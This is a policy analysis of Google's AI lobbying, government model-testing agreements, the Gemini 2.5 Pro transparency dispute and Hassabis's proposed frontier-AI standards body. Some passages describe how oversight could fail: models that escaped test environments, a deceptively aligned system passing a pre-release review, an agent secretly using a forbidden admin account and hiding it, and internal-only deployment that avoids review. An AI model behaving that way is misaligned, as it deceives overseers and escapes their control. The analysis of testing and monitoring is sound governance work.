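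The energy score is the most speculative. More electricity lets every developer train larger models sooner, which leaves less time for safety work, but it could also let American companies keep a comfortable lead and slow down when they need to.

Google asked the government to impose requirements on agencies, software suppliers and businesses that use AI, but none of its requests would have made a frontier developer test a model, report a danger or delay a release.

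### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a lawyers' summary, that the 28-page plan is not formally binding and doesn't require agencies or companies to do anything. Calling one of Google's requests "adopted" therefore means only that the White House recommended something similar to its own agencies.

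The White House plan matched Google's requests most closely on energy. It proposed quicker environmental permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, upgrades to power lines and training for electricians (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, a Georgetown University copy of the full text). It left out Google's request for closer links between regional grids and added a proposal to keep old power stations open, which Google hadn't mentioned.

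Google also got much of what it wanted on research, skills and model testing. The administration recommended more computing power and data for researchers, along with AI training and retraining for workers. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". This is close to Google's request and, like it, does not require developers to take part. The government would also set up a "toolbox" from which agencies could choose among several companies' models, as Google had suggested, but the administration's recommendations on government adoption include nothing about bundling or open data standards.

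Google got only part of what it wanted on state laws, as the White House put pressure on states but stopped well short of preemption. It recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules and told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether such rules interfere with its work. But it added that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

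Export policy mostly went against Google's requests. The recommendations in AGORA's copy of the plan include location checks on advanced chips, new controls on parts for chip-making machines and pressure on allies to match American rules. Google could welcome the stronger enforcement and a new programme to sell American AI systems abroad, but the administration didn't promise to reduce the burden on cloud providers. The plan has no recommendations on copyright, patent review, privacy law or immigration. The White House also didn't adopt "home government" testing, and it was much more hostile to international codes of conduct than Google had been.

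In several places the government went further on risk than Google had asked. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), control (keeping a system safe even if it doesn't share its developer's aims) and robustness, because developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Interpretability and control bear directly on misalignment, although the White House was mainly worried about whether the armed forces could rely on AI. It also wanted plans for responding to AI failures, which would help with mistakes. To make biological weapons harder to build, it would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

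The AI Action Plan's clearest condition for frontier developers was that the government should buy only from companies whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This condition had little to do with any of DeepMind's four risk areas.

None of this proves that Google changed anyone's mind. The president had ordered a plan for AI dominance in January, before Google wrote its submission, and thousands of others replied to the same questions. The government evidently had some influence on Google, which quoted Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris to support its case. The White House quoted the same speech in the introduction to its plan.

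### What Google has asked for since

The first recommendation in the Action Plan was another consultation, on federal rules that hold AI back. OSTP (2025), the White House science office, opened it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 27 October. Google does not appear to have replied in its own name, but CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, did in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025). OSTP asked which rules to remove, which left little room for safety proposals. Google's March filing could still influence the government's AI research strategy, because NITRD planned to consider it and the other replies again when the government updated that strategy.

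Google's policy requests changed substantially in June 2026, when it published the paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* outside any consultation. The paper proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. Google modelled it on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

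Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model would be one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, until experts could replace that figure with a test of what the model can do. Each member would have to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and matching safeguards, and independent auditors would check every year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would have to declare to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly.

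This is the first of these requests to pass the binding test, and it reverses much of what Google wrote in 2025. Google had asked for voluntary evaluations and objected to "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models, but now it asked for enforceable rules and accepted a checkpoint before models are released. It explained that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards.

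However, Google only suggested that policymakers "consider" the idea, and the duties would be fairly light at first. Until the FARO had its own standards, auditors would check whether a company followed the framework it had written for itself, and a vague framework would be easy to follow. The audit reports would stay confidential, and companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finalized them.

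The proposal clearly names misuse and partly addresses it. Google again listed only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as dangers of frontier models, and again left out misalignment. An audit of Google would still have to cover misalignment because Google DeepMind's own framework has a threshold for it, but an audit of a rival whose framework ignored the subject would not.

Google had also become more willing to accept legal duties for AI in everyday use. It wanted voluntary standards for watermarks in 2025, but by 2026 it wanted Congress to require them. It supported a federal law requiring chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide, and rules against features that encourage children to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It said that AI "might concentrate wealth" and that the government might need to strengthen unemployment insurance if data showed job losses. These proposals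 respond to some of the social harms that the safety researchers had classed as structural, including unhealthy attachment to AI companions. Google still said that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits".

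## Misuse: government testing and voluntary commitments

Google's safety researchers and its lobbyists agree most closely on misuse. Shah and colleagues want developers to find out what a hostile user could do with a model before they release it, and Google asked for federal tests of such abilities in its March 2025 submission. Britain and the United States both run such tests. Google takes part in both programmes voluntarily, but a 2025 dispute over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept a voluntary promise.

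### How a government institute tests a model

Governments test AI models through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, which is part of NIST. Neither institute can require a developer to provide a model, so every test requires an agreement with the developer.

The developer then gives the testers access, often before the public can use the model. According to NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. A public chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain information about them. Testers need the less restricted version to learn what the model can do, and the ordinary version to learn how hard it is to get past the refusals.

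They look mainly for abilities that would help someone cause serious harm. In May 2024 UK AISI published its first results, which covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to carry out tasks of many steps alone as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. A tester might give the model a practice network and see whether it can break in, or ask it laboratory questions that normally take years of training to answer.

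In a report to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that monitors a G7 code of conduct on AI, Google (2025) described how outside groups test its models. The groups design their own methods. Some work on a test full-time, others for a day or two a week. Some try by hand to make the model misbehave, and others build automated tests.

The testers usually have little time. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports that one of Google's rivals never gave an outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before a release.

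The results go to the developer and to officials. Specialists from across the American government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some of the work happens in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. UK AISI has studied more than 30 systems and publishes the overall trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public may therefore never learn how a particular Gemini model performed unless Google publishes the result.

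Neither institute can stop a release. NIST describes the purpose of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a new Gemini model could guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, Google would decide under its own Frontier Safety Framework whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

Governments also have powers that don't come from the testing agreements. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called this "improvised regulation". Developers therefore can't assume that Washington will always accept their decisions to release models, but the limits of this power are unclear.

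### Google's agreements in London and Washington

Google DeepMind has tested its "most capable models" with UK AISI since the institute opened in November 2023, according to the company's web post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The company set out the relationship in two memoranda on 11 December 2025.

Hassabis and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, signed the broader one, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on what such models can do. The agreement is "voluntary, not legally binding" and lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. It doesn't mention access before release, so Google could arguably comply by giving UK AISI a model on launch day, ahead of every other outside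 researcher.

The same memorandum covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum. The two sides wrote that taking part would neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for contracts. Still, the government is testing the company's products while discussing whether to use them, which gives each side a reason to stay on good terms.

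The narrower memorandum covers research, and Isaac and Larter list three subjects: monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI's effects on people's wellbeing, and its effects on the economy. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions the reasoning and economic work as the initial subjects but not wellbeing. The subjects go well beyond misuse. Monitoring reasoning is one of the main defences against misalignment, and the economic work concerns harms that Shah and colleagues would mostly class as structural. Google DeepMind is evidently willing to work with a government on these subjects, although a research agreement does not limit what the company may release.

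In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Under these, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do other research with them. The announcement contains no minimum period of access, no list of models and no promise to publish findings.

Google publicly joined the American programme almost 14 months after it asked for voluntary federal evaluations in March 2025, though it may have worked with the institute informally before then. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that Google's announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to clear new models with the government. Companies have more reason to cooperate voluntarily when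 the alternative is a legal duty, but there is no evidence that this was Google's reason.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

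1. The government builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
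4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

News reports, including Forlini's, often described this as a review up to 30 days before *public* release. Under the order's wording, the government gets access before the partners do, which could be well before the public gets the model. However, 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the framework's terms.

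An earlier draft, which the president rejected in May, would have allowed up to 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days but doesn't name their companies. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration also considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

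The order fits awkwardly with CAISI's work. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department already ran voluntary evaluations before release, yet the order puts the head of the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify. The order also deals only with cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at explaining how to make a virus more infectious, even though Google DeepMind has a misuse threshold for that kind of danger. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreement.

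In July the White House discussed voluntary standards with AI companies including Google, according to a Financial Times report that The Next Web (2026) summarised, though neither side confirmed the details. On 4 August officials went through the draft framework with the companies, including Google, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The White House planned to share the framework only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a hostile state could learn from them which abilities worry American officials. There seems to be less reason to hide from the public how long the tests last or what happens when a model does badly.

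Judged by the three tests for a policy request, the order names misuse and would probably reduce one kind of misuse, but it places no duty on developers. This makes it very close to what Google requested in 2025.

### What Google has promised

Google has made several public promises about testing and reporting. Four matter most here.

| Pledge | On testing | On publication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
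| White House commitments, July 2023 | "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" | "publicly reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system"; consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | "public transparency" on how the company carries out its commitments; explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part | None |
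| EU Code of Practice, signed in 2025 | Evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with exceptions | Full report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary to deal with serious risks | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks whether safeguards work | Nothing | None |

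The 2023 pledge has the plainest wording. President Biden obtained it from Google and six other companies, all listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies said they would do internal and external testing before release.

The Seoul commitments came out of an international summit and are more detailed but looser. Companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Google's Frontier Safety Framework is how it meets that promise. But companies should consider results from independent evaluators and "home governments" only "as appropriate", and they can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. Commitment VIII, which became important in the Gemini dispute, covers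 explaining how outsiders are involved.

Unlike the other three, the EU Code of Practice is backed by law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and signing the code is a recognised way to show that they do. Signatories have to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also have outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

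Kent Walker announced on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He wrote that Google was still worried that the AI Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, and he cited departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and "requirements that expose trade secrets". The last two complaints closely match Google's objections to checkpoints and disclosure in its March submission to the White House. The Act would have applied to Google whether it signed or not, so its signature is weak evidence that it wanted these duties. It is some evidence of cooperation, though, because Meta refused to sign.

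The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text, which first requires companies to have internal controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

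The accord covers more of Google DeepMind's research than Google's 2025 submission did. It mentions alignment, and its promise about hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models escaped their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents. Pichai, who signed for Google, pointed to the company's work to detect "misuse or misalignment" before it releases products, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk*.

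But each company would choose its own auditor, and the auditor would have no power to delay a model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the deal as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The companies accepted, however, that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which is further than Google was willing to go in 2025.

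### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, twelve days after it sent its comments to the White House. Google called the model "experimental", but the public could use it. The company did not publish a model card with the release.

When Fortune asked about this on 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune argued in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that the missing report appeared to violate the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the G7 code. It noted that companies had committed under the G7 code to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities and limitations.

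PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, reconstructed what happened next in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 16 April Google released a "Preview" version, which PauseAI considers essentially the same model, with a model card that did not mention testing by anybody outside Google. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them. PauseAI found that Google did not name the testers or say whether a government was among them in any further technical report up to June.

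On 22 April, Google reported to the OECD that external groups, including "a government body", had tested an older model, Gemini 1.5. Google didn't name that body either.

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The signatories warned that releasing the model without details of its safety tests "sets a dangerous precedent" (TIME) and accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to give a timetable for publishing safety evaluations (MLex, 2025, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*). Three more parliamentarians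 later signed.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. The institute's work could have influenced later versions, but not the decision to release the model to the public in March.

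### Which promises did Google break?

The letter's supporters made several accusations at once, and they are not equally strong.

Google probably assessed the model's risks before releasing it, as the Seoul commitments required. It said it had done internal tests first, and there is no good evidence that it hadn't. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment, because the first report came late and left out external testing.

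**Google should have let UK AISI test the model first.** This was a reasonable expectation, since governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to work together on testing new models before and after release. But they did not specifically promise this for every model. The Seoul text says only that companies should consider evaluations by home governments and other bodies "as appropriate", and Google's home government is arguably the American one, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Giving UK AISI late access was disappointing, but it did not break the Seoul commitments.

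**Google published the model card too late.** The card came out 22 days after the release. Neither the 2023 pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline, so a lawyer could defend the delay. But it broke the promise in substance for those three weeks, because people were using the system without the document that is supposed to tell them what it can do and where it is unsafe. Google's best argument is that the March version was experimental, but the pledges make no exception for experimental models that the public can use.

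**The strongest accusation is that Google didn't say whether governments had tested the model.** Under Commitment VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, so Google could have met the commitment by saying that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Although reporters had asked, Google didn't give a clear answer about UK AISI until August. On a fair reading, it broke the commitment for about five months. Google could reply that Commitment VIII covers its general process and not each model, and that the OECD report described that process. But that report explains very little, because it mentions an unnamed "government body" for a different model.

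The letter relied on the Seoul commitments, but the 2023 pledge may be the bigger problem for Google. It promised internal and external testing of AI systems "before their release". The evaluations that Google described to Fortune in April sound internal, and the updated model card doesn't identify the external testers. Google broke the clearest promise it had made if all of them, like UK AISI, got the model only after 25 March, but not if any had it earlier.

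Google was not the only company to fall short, and some people who agreed with the accusation thought Meta and xAI were much worse at publishing safety results. PauseAI UK had an obvious reason to choose Google DeepMind, the only frontier laboratory with its headquarters in Britain. This doesn't excuse Google, but it makes the dispute poor evidence that Google takes its promises less seriously than its rivals do. The dispute is better evidence of a weakness in the promises. The companies set no dates and named no one to judge compliance, so members of Parliament and a campaign group ended up judging it from news reports and changes to a PDF.

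### Testing and reporting on later models

Google's practice improved after the letter, though outsiders can't tell how much the letter contributed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a separate safety report the same month. That report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), follows the risk areas in the September 2025 version of the framework. Google also said it had given UK AISI early access to the model. Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that had tested Google's models, including Gemini 3. The parliamentarians had wanted this kind of information about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

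In July 2026 Google said it had given the American government access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. Sharing it made sense because a system built for cybersecurity work could be unusually useful to hackers. At the time, the framework under the June order was still a draft, and Google had not yet signed the September accord.

This is good evidence that Google accepts government testing for misuse, but it doesn't show that Google would accept a duty to be tested. The accord also would not prevent a repeat of the 2025 dispute, because a company could follow all four layers and still release a model with no public report and refuse to name its auditor. In Europe, a signatory of the Code of Practice is supposed to send a report to the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market, but the public may see only a summary. California has required developers since January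 2026 to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer that took three weeks to publish its report would now be breaking that law, one of the state laws on frontier models that Google asked Washington to override.

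## Misalignment: Hassabis's proposals for new institutions

Google's March 2025 submission and its June 2026 policy paper both leave out misalignment, although it is one of the two risks for which Google DeepMind's researchers developed a strategy. Demis Hassabis has been more open about it, and since 2023 he has suggested several institutions for keeping advanced AI under control. In July 2026 he published a plan specific enough to count as a policy request.

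### From a "Cern for AI safety" to an American standards body

In October 2023 Hassabis argued that the world should take AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis (International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*). He wanted to build up international institutions gradually, starting with one like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments (DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*). A "Cern for AI safety" would follow, named after the particle-physics laboratory that many countries run together. One day there might also be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to audit AI. By 2025 he had added a body modelled on the United Nations.

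These ideas suit the problem of misalignment better than most of Google's requests. A shared laboratory could study alignment without racing to sell a product, and inspectors could examine a model during training. But Hassabis didn't specify what any government should do, and only the auditor could have placed a duty on developers.

Hassabis still had no specific plan at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He was sure only that the rules had "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete. A month later, Google asked the White House to secure American leadership in AI.

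In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, and he returned to the idea of a CERN for AI. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright pointed out, in a newsletter reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), that this was easy to say because nobody expected all the rivals to agree. That's fair, and the answer gave governments little to act on.

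By June 2026 Hassabis was proposing something smaller. At a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to people who spoke anonymously to CNBC (The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026)). Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate with "the international democratic community" (Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026)). Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but the meeting produced no binding commitments. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also described the idea as a forum for "the different democratic countries" (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)).

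A forum of democracies would exclude China. In January Hassabis had considered an agreement among Western countries useless by itself, but in June he proposed starting with one. The most likely reason for the change is that a worldwide agreement was not going to happen soon, while Washington had just started to intervene in the release of frontier models.

### How the standards body would work

Hassabis set out the American body in detail in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he had been working on the plan for months and decided to publish it after the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

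Hassabis writes that people will need strong safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning systems that act on their own and help to build their successors. He never uses the word "misalignment" in the essay. He says cyberattacks have already arrived, nuclear and biological threats may come soon, and the danger of losing control is "on the horizon".

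His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' regulator that also inspired Google's June proposal. FINRA is private, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI version would work as follows:

1. **Money and control.** The industry would provide most of the funding, because technical experts and large-scale testing are expensive. The federal government would oversee the body. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.
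2. **Deciding who is covered.** A model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks, which the body would keep updating. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The rules would cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and would exempt weaker models from startups and universities.
3. **Good practice.** The body would encourage frontier labs to publish model cards, protect their computer systems, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.
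4. **Voluntary review.** Labs would share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved.
5. **Mandatory review.** Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
6. **After release.** Labs would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses that came to light later.
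7. **Emergencies.** If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to do well on those questions. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months to begin with.

Most of the tests are about misuse. For example, they would measure whether a model can help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Hassabis also suggests watermarking AI-generated images, which would make it a little harder to pass off a fake photograph as real.

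Two of his suggestions concern misalignment. The first is to test AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to bypass their safeguards. For example, a tester might ask an agent to repair a database without using an administrator's account, in a setup where that account would make the repair much easier. The tester would then check whether the agent used the account anyway and whether it admitted this in its report. Breaking the rule and hiding the evidence would be a small-scale version of what Shah and colleagues fear most.

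The second is to make sure that models produce "human-readable output tokens", the text in which a model works through a problem. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on monitoring this written reasoning. If developers let models reason in a shorthand that nobody could follow, perhaps because it was faster, monitoring it would not be useful. A common rule would stop one developer from gaining an advantage that way, but it would not guarantee that the written reasoning was honest or complete.

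The deception tests are limited because a deceptively aligned system would find it relatively easy to behave well in a review shortly before release. They would probably catch clumsy deception before skilful deception. They are also less certain to happen, since Hassabis writes that assessments "should" cover cybersecurity and biological threats, but that tests of agents "could" look for deception.

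### How the elements score

In the table, "named" means that Hassabis connects the element with the risk in substance, since he doesn't use the paper's terms.

| Element | Misuse | Misalignment | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funding, federal oversight, independent majority | Not named; helps only through the tests | Not named; helps only through the tests | No |
| Benchmarks that define a frontier model | – | – | No; decides who is covered |
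| Good practice for frontier labs | Not named; helps | Not named; helps a little | No; "encouraged" |
| Tests of cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities | Named; helps | – | Only under mandatory review |
| Tests for deception and evasion of safeguards | – | Named; helps partly | Only under mandatory review, if included |
| Human-readable reasoning | – | Named; helps for now | Only under mandatory review, if included |
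| Watermarks on images | Not named; helps a little | – | Only under mandatory review, if included |
| Voluntary review, up to 30 days | Named; helps | Named; helps a little | No |
| Mandatory review for the US market | Named; helps more | Named; helps if the tests cover deception | Yes |
| Repairs after release | Not named; helps | – | Unclear |
| Coordinated slowdown | Not named; could help | Not named; could help | Unclear |

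Mandatory review is the strongest of Hassabis's proposals, because a developer could not legally deploy a model in the United States if the model failed review. Google's March 2025 submission contains no similar measure. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were "effective and robust", or by when, so the voluntary stage could last for years.

The slowdown is hard to assess because its purpose is so general. It would give researchers more time to work on alignment and might also relieve the competitive pressure that Shah and colleagues class as a structural risk. But "coordinating" could mean anything from hosting a meeting to giving an order.

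### Praise and objections

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", the Los Angeles Times reported. By then all three leading laboratories had published similar ideas, which Axios compared in *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block dangerous models from the day it began work. Altman preferred an international forum, more like the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage. Amodei's version would be binding soonest. Hassabis considered the three compatible and said that "we needed something concrete rather than abstract".

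The agreement among the companies that the body would regulate also worries some critics. Axios pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to deal with a complicated certification process, while a startup might not. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argued that the exemption for weaker models avoids this problem, but a startup would lose the exemption as soon as its model became good enough to compete with Google's.

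The exemption does not address another kind of capture, in which a regulator becomes too friendly with the companies that fund it. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, on his blog, thezvi. He agreed with Peter Wildeford, who thought FINRA was a poor model because of the risk of capture and no substitute for full government action. Mowshowitz argued that AI would need its own SEC as well as its own FINRA. Hassabis's proposal includes federal oversight and an independent majority, so the disagreement is partly about how strong the overseer would be. There is currently no obvious candidate for that role, since even CAISI depends on voluntary agreements.

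Brookings, a Washington think tank that receives donations from Google, had already objected to the version that Hassabis outlined at the G7. It argued that companies should not write the standards without governments and civil society, and that governments had to be able to enforce them. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can get violators blacklisted in the financial markets. The July essay partly addresses the enforcement objection by proposing mandatory review. Neither the essay nor Hassabis's description of the board to Axios reserves a place for civil society.

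A more basic difficulty is that the body would be American. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asked why foreign companies would submit to it, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. The only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market. That may be enough for a company that wants American customers, but it wouldn't stop a developer abroad from posting a model's weights online. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. If he is right, that is a strong argument that an American body would not be enough. He presents it as a starting point and hopes other countries would adopt the framework.

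Several critics thought the plan far too weak for the danger Hassabis describes. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it would test whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That criticism fits the voluntary stage but is slightly unfair to the mandatory one, in which a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. Aaron Scher doubted that the body could order, verify or enforce a slowdown. The essay gives no test result that would trigger one and no method for checking that a lab had complied. Hassabis writes only that a slowdown could happen "if deemed necessary", without saying who would decide.

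Eli Tyre raised what may be the most important gap for misalignment, asking whether a company could escape the scheme by never releasing its model and using it internally to build more powerful ones. Under the wording of Hassabis's essay it probably could, because the review begins with a planned release. Google DeepMind's own framework already promises broader checks than the proposed regulator would make, as its assessments of misalignment include high-risk uses inside the company.

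Others objected to the whole approach. Connor Leahy wanted governments to ban superintelligence rather than "give industry regulatory power", while Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, thought existing laws were enough. Mowshowitz judged the plan an improvement and "the least you could do". That seems right. Even the voluntary stage would extend outside testing to deception, which the White House's June order on cyberattacks does not cover, but the plan is a modest response to a technology that Hassabis compares with the discovery of fire.

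Hassabis mostly answered doubts by saying that the current arrangements were worse. Google, too, had been discussing its newest models with the government, and he told Bloomberg that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable". In July he said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, and that the next step was to make it happen, "not just publish a blog post". He had already briefed the Trump administration and European officials, and he planned to meet policymakers in Washington the following week.

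### Slowing down, and the Dublin speech

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of frontier AI. Hassabis wrote the same day that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, and connected it with "our proposal" for a standards body, according to NDTV (2026). In January he had supported a hypothetical pause if everyone joined, but he now backed an actual call to slow down without a guarantee that everyone would. His post set no date or limit for Google.

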